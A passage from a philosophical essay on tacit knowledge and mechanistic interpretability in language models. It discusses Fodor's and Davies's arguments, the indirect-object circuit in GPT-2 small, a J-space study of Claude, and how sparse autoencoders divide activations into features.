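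For causal systematicity, Budding relies on 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's activations until it could no longer complete sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. MLP layers in the middle of the network were important. The researchers then changed the weights of one such layer so that the vector for the Eiffel Tower would retrieve Rome instead of Paris. If many prompts depend on one process, editing that process should change the answers to all of them and leave unrelated answers alone. The edits largely carried over to paraphrases of the original prompt and left most other facts intact, though neither result was perfect. Budding concludes that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models, but leaves open whether it is knowledge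 in any richer sense.

She also reports the main difficulty with this evidence. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers where the first method had located the fact. A successful edit shows that a change in that layer can affect all the relevant answers, but not that the model originally stored the fact there. Budding also says that a causal common factor may extend over several layers. The experiments give more support to the claim that the prompts have a shared cause than to any claim about where that cause begins and ends.

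The chess program is a different case on this account. If it works by counting squares, its early queen moves have a common cause, but that cause also produces moves by other pieces. So if the program tacitly knows anything, it knows that mobility is good. The designer's remark was useful for predicting the program's moves, but it didn't identify the rule that the program follows.

### Fodor's case for constituents

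Fodor defended the stronger sense in an appendix to *Psychosemantics* (1987), republished in 1990 as *Why there STILL has to be a language of thought*. He addressed it to "Aunty", an imaginary representative of established opinion. Aunty accepts that there are beliefs and desires with definite contents, that they may turn out to be brain states, and that they interact to cause behaviour, but she asks why any of this has to involve a language. Frances Egan, in a paper on the appendix, divides Fodor's thesis into two claims: that a belief is a relation to an internal symbol that means what the person believes, and that such symbols have the constituent structure of a language. Aunty could accept the first claim and reject the second.

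One of Fodor's arguments starts from a principle about complex effects. Suppose that events of three kinds, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, normally have these effects:

$$c_1 \to e_1, \qquad c_2 \to e_2, \qquad c_3 \to e_1 \text{ and } e_2$$

Fodor says that if $c_1$ normally causes one effect, $c_2$ normally causes another, and $c_3$ normally causes both, then, other things being equal, it is reasonable to infer that $c_3$ is a complex event with $c_1$ and $c_2$ among its constituents. For example, an intention to raise your left hand normally makes you raise it, an intention to hop on your right foot normally makes you hop on it, and an intention to do both normally makes you do both. So the intention to do both probably contains the other two. If the same reasoning works for thoughts in general, complex thoughts have simpler thoughts as constituents.

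The weak step is the principle itself. Suppose a panel has three buttons. The first rings a bell, the second lights a lamp, and the third does both. The third button does not contain the other two, but we can reasonably infer that its wires lead to the same bell and lamp, and perhaps to the same switches along the way. The complex effect is evidence of shared causes somewhere between the button and the result, but those causes need not be parts of the event that started the process. A defender of Fodor can answer that someone had to wire the third button separately, and that separate wiring for each intention is implausible in creatures with indefinitely many possible intentions. The argument then depends on how many combinations there are.

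Fodor had already relied on large numbers in his 1975 book. As Dennett reports, he argued there that an animal that considers its actions must represent the available options, and that these can be of unlimited complexity. Dennett doubts this is true of moles, chickens or fish. He suggests they may need only four basic kinds of behaviour (fighting, fleeing, feeding and mating), with perhaps a dozen variations on each. That would make 48 options, few enough for each to have its own code, like the voltages in the first Valentine machine.

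Fodor's argument from systematicity doesn't need unlimited numbers. Systematicity is the fact that certain abilities come together, so that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Jay Atlas, in *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
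2. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought that it normally expresses.
3. So anyone who can grasp the first sentence's thought can also grasp the second's.
4. The best explanation is that each thought involves a relation to a complex entity, whose constituents are MARY, JOHN and X LOVES Y.
5. So thought has constituent structure.

Dennett's doubts about animals might lead someone to restrict the third step to people, but the fourth step is the one that matters here. The first Valentine machine can represent both facts about John and Mary only because its builder included both codes, and the same design would work with just one. In the second machine, the parts needed for one representation are already enough for the other. That counts in favour of constituents, but they don't guarantee both abilities, since an engineer could add a circuit that blocks Mary's name from the first cell.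 The machine would then have all the constituents but only one of the two abilities. Fodor must therefore also assume that the processes operating on the constituents let them combine freely. Someone who explains systematicity without constituents needs a different assumption, about why training or evolution supplies related abilities together. The argument is a comparison of what each explanation has to assume, and it cannot rule either out.

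### From common causes to syntax

Davies argued for syntax from a different starting point in "Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought" (1991). Someone who has the concept of a bachelor is prepared to infer that any man they think is a bachelor is unmarried. Davies held that these inferences must have a common cause, because otherwise the person would have separate habits rather than a grasp of one concept. For a single causal process to respond to all these thoughts, they must share a property that engages it, and that property is syntactic. He concluded that our ordinary picture of ourselves as thinkers commits us to a language of thought.

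The argument shows that a theorist cannot both posit a common cause and deny that the states that activate it have anything in common. But it doesn't establish constituents, as a third machine makes clear. Suppose one storage cell records facts about Carla and Tom in this way:

| Fact | Voltage |
|---|---|
| Carla is tall | 6 |
| Carla is rich | 2 |
| Tom is tall | 3 |
| Tom is rich | 1 |

One circuit prints Carla's address at every even voltage, and another orders a long bed at every multiple of 3. Each circuit is a common cause for the cases it handles and responds to a property those states share. At 6 volts both circuits act, so Carla gets a long bed. A state can therefore have two syntactic properties, as the 6-volt state does, without consisting of a part for Carla and a part for tallness.

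As Budding explains, Davies uses "syntax" for the physical properties of an input that determine its causal consequences. The voltages have syntax in that sense, so the machine is consistent with Davies's conclusion, but it counts against reading that conclusion as support for Fodor's stronger claim. Davies's argument supports an intermediate claim, that each thought has several properties that recur in other thoughts and that different processes can respond to.

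### Mechanism sketches

In "Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience" (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver raised a further objection, arguing that functional analyses such as Cummins's are sketches of mechanisms. A full mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. A functional analysis describes the activities but omits some of the structures that perform them, so it is incomplete. Piccinini and Craver do not demand every physical detail, but they argue that function and structure constrain each other. If no structure in the system can do what the analysis assigns to a part, the analysis is false, however well it fits the behaviour.

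Piccinini had earlier applied the mechanistic account to internal symbols in *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, a comment on a paper by Susan Schneider. Schneider had proposed sorting symbols by their total computational role, which includes every law of cognitive science that mentions them. One worry is that no two people would then share a symbol, because no two minds are exactly alike. Piccinini recommended looking only at a symbol's effect on the machine's basic operations. He regards symbols as components of a computing mechanism or as states of its components, so a mechanistic explanation that identifies the components will also settle which symbols are the same. Researchers could proceed one component at a time without first testing every possible computation.

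Schneider replied that when cognitive scientists divide a capacity into functions, they generally do not say how to individuate the states that pass between the subsystems. Computer science is the exception. She agreed that one could sort the states by their role in an algorithm if one knew the algorithm, but asked what the basic operations of a brain would be. Engineers know the basic operations of a transformer, down to every multiplication. But a researcher who posits components also needs to know which patterns in the activations to treat as single states, and can't learn this from a list of multiplications.

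Two philosophers have defended explanations that leave out structure. In "Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation" (2011), Daniel Weiskopf argued that a psychological model can be a good explanation even if its elements do not correspond to distinct parts of the brain. One element may depend on many scattered structures, and several elements may depend on the same structure. In "Mechanism or Bust?" (2017), Lawrence Shapiro also argued that functional explanation is independent of mechanistic explanation, but without relying on the usual argument that many different physical structures can perform the same function.

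Weiskopf is right that a component need not occupy a place of its own. In transformers, for example, a component may spread over many neurons. But this doesn't count against the demand that something in the system perform the function. Drayson argues that psychologists can state generalisations about vehicles that they would miss if they described only the neurons that realise those vehicles. An account of vehicles is more specific than a list of functions, but it still leaves out most of the physical detail. We could describe the second Valentine machine as having one state for the lover and another for the beloved, and explain its errors in those terms, without knowing whether the states are voltages or gear positions. Someone can therefore reject Piccinini and Craver's view of physical structure and still think that an explanation should describe syntactic form.

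How much detail an explanation lacks also depends on its purpose. An opponent needs only the remark about the queen to win a game, but a programmer who wants to correct the habit needs to know about the rule for counting squares.

### What a functional explanation still has to claim

Suppose a researcher says that one component of a language model passes information about a city to another, which uses it to name the country, but doesn't specify the form of the message. This still implies that the state passed between them is different for Paris than for Berlin, and that the receiving component responds to the difference. Otherwise, no information about the city would reach the answer by this route. So the state must have some syntactic form in the weaker sense, even if nobody has described it.

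If the researcher adds that the same process handles every prompt about Paris, those prompts must also produce states that share a property. Intervening on the process should then change all the answers that depend on it without changing the answers about Berlin. If each intervention changed only one answer about Paris, the model would have separate processes for those answers, and the explanation would be wrong even though it had predicted every answer correctly before the interventions.

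The explanation also depends on the parts having stable jobs, and Dennett came to think that they don't always have them. He had long favoured a hierarchy of homunculi, but Douglas Hofstadter persuaded him that homunculi can be made to do a larger job in very different ways. In nature, a good design can emerge from a great deal of activity that makes no sense locally and isn't "for" anything until a larger process uses it. If the message about the city depends on activity of this kind, the researcher may have a correct account of what happens overall even though no component has that job.

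The researcher has not claimed that a separate constituent of the message represents the city. The state might combine the city with the question asked about it, as 6 volts combined Carla with tallness. To make that machine represent that Tom is tall, we would have to halve the voltage, because it has no part for Carla that we could replace with one for Tom. A researcher who knows only the functions of the two components can't tell whether replacing part of a message would change which city it represents without changing the question. Experiments on variable binding in transformers test this kind of replacement.

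## Attention-head circuits read as homuncular explanations

One of the best-known explanations of a transformer assigns jobs to several groups of attention heads and names each group after its job. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. To their knowledge, their explanation was the most detailed attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a complete behaviour of a language model. It is now a historical result, since GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and is tiny by current standards.

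The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the model's top choice among all tokens.

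### The division of labour

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads in seven classes carry it out. For the sentence about Mary and John, the classes work as follows:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
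| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |
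| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | mostly copies names when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for "subject". No attention head in this circuit has to identify indirect objects, and each head's task is simpler than the whole circuit's, as a homuncular explanation requires.

The induction heads also show how a component's role depends on the capacity we are explaining. Two of them pass the usual test on random tokens, so at the second "John" we would expect them to raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

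The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. An ordinary interchange intervention on a head changes everything downstream of it, so it can't show whether the head influenced another component directly or through intermediaries. Path patching isolates the direct influence of a head *h* on a receiver *r*, such as the queries of a later head:

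1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Paul went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to"), and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, replacing *h*'s output with its value from the other version and holding every other head's output at its original value.
3. Record what *r* would receive in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only *r* to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

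The second step freezes the other heads, so *h* can affect *r* only along the residual stream and through MLP layers. The researchers first used the method to find three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose direct effect on the logits strongly favoured the right name, and called them name movers. They then searched for heads that affected the name movers' queries, and then for heads that supplied those heads with information.

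### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, the researchers knocked out the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that there is a name at a certain position but removes the information that one name occurs twice. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. Three criteria follow:

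- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set *K* of the circuit's heads. In other words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally when both lose the same heads.
- Minimality requires that for each head *v* there is some set *K* for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

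Completeness matters because a model may contain two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is sufficient. An explanation that mentions only one is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. The 26 heads passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets contained heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation, so the model's redundancy evidently doesn't follow the boundaries between the named jobs.

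Faithfulness alone could not have singled out this circuit either. A 13-head version that left out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few other heads differed from the full model by only 0.1.

The researchers found the backup name movers when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They kept eight of these heads, using a cut-off for effect size that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The eight form a class mainly because of what they do after the name movers are knocked out, which is a much looser basis for counting components as the same than the one that groups the name movers.

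Later research revised several parts of this account. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues argued that one of these heads has a more general function. When earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. This helps explain the compensation, since the head has less to suppress once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues had also suggested that the backup heads result from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in models trained without dropout. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, so the 87% figure applies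 to one ablation procedure.

### Inside a name mover

Homuncular explanation next divides each worker's job. The job of a name mover, such as head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), divides into attending and copying.

The copying depends on the product $W_O W_V$. To see what a head would write if it attended only to a given name, the researchers took the residual stream at that name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by this product and converted the result into logits. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the product for the negative heads, the figure was 98%.

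The other part depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score that determines how much the head attends from the final position to position *j* is

$$s_j = (W_Q x_{\text{end}}) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

Because the residual stream is a running total, we can split its value at the final position, $x_{\text{end}}$, into the S-inhibition heads' contribution, *m*, and the rest, *r*:

$$s_j = (W_Q r) \cdot (W_K x_j) + (W_Q m) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

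The S-inhibition heads can perform their function only if the second term is lower at "John" than at "Mary". Replacing the path from all four heads to the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as this account predicts.

By Dennett's standard, this fully discharges the name mover as a homunculus, because multiplying by a fixed matrix takes no intelligence and the head has no inner agent that recognises names. But a transformer meets that standard before anyone has explained anything, because we know from the start that it consists of simple arithmetic. It is more useful to ask, as Cummins does, how much of the gap between the arithmetic and the task is explained by the organisation of the parts. For copying, the organisation explains a good deal, since the test shows that one particular matrix preserves the identity of names. For attention,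 the analysis shows only that *m* lowers a score. The heads that produced *m* are the ones that single out "John", and we do not yet know what they put in it.

The explanation also leaves out some components. The researchers did not analyse the MLP layers, yet the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate-token heads' matrices for lack of time. The discharge of homunculi is therefore well advanced for the name movers, but not for the whole circuit.

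### A name or a position

The message *m* could turn attention away from "John" in two ways. It could carry the repeated name, which would lower the score wherever the key contains that name, or it could carry the position of the first "John", which would lower the score at that position whatever name is there. The label "S-inhibition" fits both equally well, and both give "Mary" in the example sentence.

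It is easy to misdescribe what each head does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit and earlier heads pass along the names' identity. The description gets the overall division of labour roughly right, but Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention, and that the name's identity is the smaller part of what these heads contribute.

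To separate the two signals, the researchers ran the model on the original sentences but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those the heads produced on altered sentences. The table shows which kind of sentence supplied the replacement outputs when the model was reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The figures are averages over many such sentences, and a negative figure means the model scored "John" above "Mary".

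| Sentence that supplied the outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna …, Paul gave | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
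| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

If the message carried only the name, the fourth row should match the first, because "John" is the repeated name in both. Instead, the model switched its preference to "John". If the message carried only the position, the second row should match the first, but the difference fell by 1.10. So the message carries both. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

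$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *n* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. The position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The relevant position seems to be relative. When the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the subject, the result hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). Further patching traced the position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the signal in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads' own outputs, while altering the name but keeping its position had less than 8%. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the name more directly, because they attend to the second "John".

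Unlike the job titles, this experiment sorts the messages by properties to which the name movers respond, which is syntactic individuation in the weaker sense. It doesn't show which numbers in the vector carry the name and which carry the position, and the researchers admit that they can't fully answer that question.

The distinction also affects what we should expect from unfamiliar text. In "John and Mary went to the store. John had a good day. John gave a bottle of milk to", "John" appears twice before the final sentence. A message carrying one position would cover only one of those occurrences, whereas a message carrying the name would cover both. The model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of such sentences. We would expect such a low rate if the message includes the name, though the heads might also send two positions.

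The researchers wrote these sentences as a control for a harder set, in which "Mary" had the good day. Both names repeat in the harder set, so a procedure that discards every repeated name has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small did much worse on those sentences, but still preferred "Mary" about 77% of the time. The three-step procedure correctly predicts that the model will have trouble, but not that it will usually succeed. Wang and colleagues note that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the last "John", a case their analysis doesn't cover.

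### Is it a mechanistic explanation?

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should look for mechanisms in trained networks as biologists do in organisms. They borrow three procedures from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned.

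Their main example has all three. Chris Olah and colleagues traced a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same plan, and it responded to images much as the original did. The work on GPT-2 small has the first two procedures but nothing comparable to the third. Running 26 heads with the others replaced by their average outputs shows that the 26 can perform most of the task with the help of the remaining layers, but it doesn't show that anyone understands them well enough to build them. An engineer building them would have to decide whether the S-inhibition heads should send a name, a position or both.

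One objection is that neural networks have no parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook reply that functional parts need not coincide with neurons or layers, and that only experiments can show how far a network can be decomposed. The indirect-object circuit supports this reply. It divides into groups of heads with different effects, but its large failures of completeness show that the division is imperfect.

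A second objection is that networks are not genuine mechanisms. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must include every causally relevant part, but a network is a mathematical description that omits the hardware. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) answers that we can treat explanations of networks as mechanism sketches in Piccinini and Craver's sense. These sketches leave out physical details that rarely matter to the computation, and they can stop at whatever parts a discipline regards as unproblematic.

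This is a good reason to ignore differences between computer chips, but not to leave out what the S-inhibition heads send, which affects the computation on any chip. On Rabiza's own account, computing is the manipulation of vehicles that the system can reliably distinguish, so an explanation of the mechanism should specify which differences between vehicles matter.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this demand part of their standard of success. They distinguish the faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured, which compares outputs, from "explanatory faithfulness", which is how closely the intermediate states an explanation predicts at each layer match the model's own. The claim "S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the subject" cannot yet be assessed by this standard, because it predicts no particular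 state. The claim about name and position signals comes closer, since it at least implies which inputs should produce interchangeable messages.

One objection to this standard is that a complete printout of the activations would match them perfectly and explain nothing, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to compress what it describes. They also argue that each model has only one ideal explanation, which other explanations should match. If several equally good decompositions exist instead, an explanation could fail to match one of them and still be correct.

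### A larger subsystem found by its role

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied similar reasoning to a much larger component. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once, and that this part is what a person can report and reason with. The researchers looked for internal states in Claude that the model could put into words.

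They began by measuring how small changes in the residual stream at one layer affect its final value at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t*. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that produces logits gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "spider", for example, makes the model more disposed to output "spider" now or later. The "J-space" consists of sums of a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

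The researchers chose these vectors for their effect on what the model says, but the vectors also affect reasoning that the model never puts into words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, it answered "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. The researchers also split the model's representation of the intermediate step into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed 61% of answers. Swapping the rest changed 28%, and only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space.

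Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, though it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy collapsed on two-step questions but fell much less on mathematics problems if the model could write out its working. These results are more mixed than Anthropic's summary, which says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space.

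The J-space is a set of states that different later components use for different purposes. Although the word "workspace" may suggest the inner viewer that Descartes warned against, the explanation needs no agent who inspects all these states, so it doesn't bring back the regress. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the same change could alter the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave.

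That experiment worked less well for other categories. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength, and it did poorly on numbers. Gurnee and colleagues offer two interpretations of the number results. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside the J-space in a form that differs from the vectors for number words. Separate results show that the first is at least possible, since Claude can break lines of text at the right width without any number words appearing in the J-space. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would have to find the states the model uses for small numbers and test whether it uses the same state in several different calculations.

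## Features: components found in activations

Wang and colleagues couldn't say which part of the S-inhibition heads' output vector carries the name and which carries the position. A transformer's architecture divides the network into heads and neurons, but it doesn't divide a vector into the separate pieces of information it carries. Many researchers now look for these divisions by training a second network on the first network's activations, and they call the components they find "features".

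### Why neurons are poor components

The most obvious way to divide an activation vector is into single neurons. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would respond only to the colour red and another only to dogs' snouts. But many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a description of what such a neuron does can only list those things.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more if the angles only have to be wide. For example, two neurons whose outputs can be negative could represent three properties in these directions:

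| Property | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| snout | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| wheel | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose a later component measures how far the activation points in the "red" direction. It gets 1 from a picture that is only red and −0.5 from one that only contains a snout, so it can avoid mistakes by ignoring negative values. A red picture with a snout produces the activation (0.5, 0.87), which gives weaker but still correct signals of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for snout and −1 for wheel. If all three properties occur together, the vectors cancel out and none of the properties can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if few of the properties occur at once. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's value depends on all three properties and the second's on two. If the superposition hypothesis is true, neurons make poor components because the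 network's vehicles are directions that run across many neurons.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" can refer to a direction (the vehicle) or to the property it represents (the content). *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses within single papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but they also wrote that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are contents. The word also covers several kinds of vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, items in a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit.

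The ambiguity makes some claims look better supported than they are. "The model has a feature for Arabic" may mean that the model's behaviour depends on whether a text is in Arabic, which we can check from its inputs and outputs. It may also mean that one direction in the activations carries this information, which is a claim about the model's internal form. Lewis Smith avoids the problem in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) by calling the directions "atoms" and using "feature" only for what they represent.

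### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without being told what any of them should mean. It rewrites an activation vector *x*, which has *n* numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of *m*, where *m* is usually larger than *n*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the equations as

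$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, gives every item in the dictionary a strength. These items are the latents, and the function σ sets most of their strengths to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction, which is a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adds up the results. The two *b* vectors are constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

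$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The third appears only in some designs, for example to revive latents that have stopped responding to any input. The original design uses the sum of the strengths as its penalty and fixes every direction's length at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. A newer design, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

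A latent is defined by its encoder row, which determines when it is active, and its decoder column, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training selects both because they help to reconstruct the activations with few active latents. This criterion differs from all four that philosophers and interpretability researchers have used for components. A direction is a sort of location, but training doesn't choose it for where it lies. The loss also has no term for what a latent means or for how later layers respond to it. Treating latents as the model's components therefore assumes that the directions that describe the activations most compactly are also the ones the model uses.

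After finding a latent, researchers attach a meaning to it by reading the texts on which it is most active or having a language model summarise them. According to *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, neuroscientists usually work in the opposite order, starting with an experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus, and looking for neural signals that correlate with it.

There is good evidence that latents are easier to label than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) compared 100 random latents from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable, and a separate test found them more specific. But a good label is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes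 that automated methods can produce plausible explanations even for random components.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend testing a latent's causal role by checking whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether it also contains other concepts. A latent can fail the first test because other latents carry the same information, much as an attention head can have a backup. These tests use causal role only to check components that a different criterion has already picked out.

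### Could a catalogue of features be complete?

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature of a model and check whether each is safe. Smith argues that this plan depends on two assumptions:

1. All, or nearly all, of the features that a network uses correspond to directions in its activations.
2. Each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

If both assumptions are true, a large enough catalogue describes the whole computation. Smith accepts a weaker version of the first, that *many* features correspond to directions, and thinks there is now considerable evidence for it. But finding many examples of one kind of representation doesn't show that there are no other kinds.

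To challenge the second assumption, Smith imagines a direction that counts how often an internal procedure has run. It would have a precise function but match no property of the text, so reading the texts that activate it would probably not reveal what it does. He also describes latents in small language models that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but appeared to have a narrower role on the texts that activated them most strongly. He concludes that a latent's meaning depends on its use in the network and may differ from one circuit to another.

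Smith draws on Dennett's account of tacit representation to challenge the first assumption. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, there may be no internal state that represents its reasons. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example doesn't show that language models have tacit knowledge of this kind. But it does show that a system's ability to do something doesn't imply that a direction exists for it. Even where a direction exists, we may not know what it represents, since a latent that responds to Arabic could reflect the model's recognition of either the alphabet or the grammar.

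The counter is a problem for inferring a latent's meaning from the texts that activate it, but not for the claim that directions are vehicles. A researcher could still identify the counter by changing its value and observing that the procedure stops early. The second assumption is therefore much easier to give up than the first, provided that researchers also identify latents by their causal role.

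### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

The latents also change with the size of the dictionary. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. The penalty on using many latents can reward divisions that the model doesn't make, so this feature splitting may do more than add harmless detail.

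Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it uses six perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with six latents can reconstruct a blue square as blue plus square, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, so the "blue square" latent needs a strength of only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. Training a large enough autoencoder will therefore favour nine latents even though the model uses six directions.

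Leask and colleagues ask whether real autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the inserted latent duplicated it.

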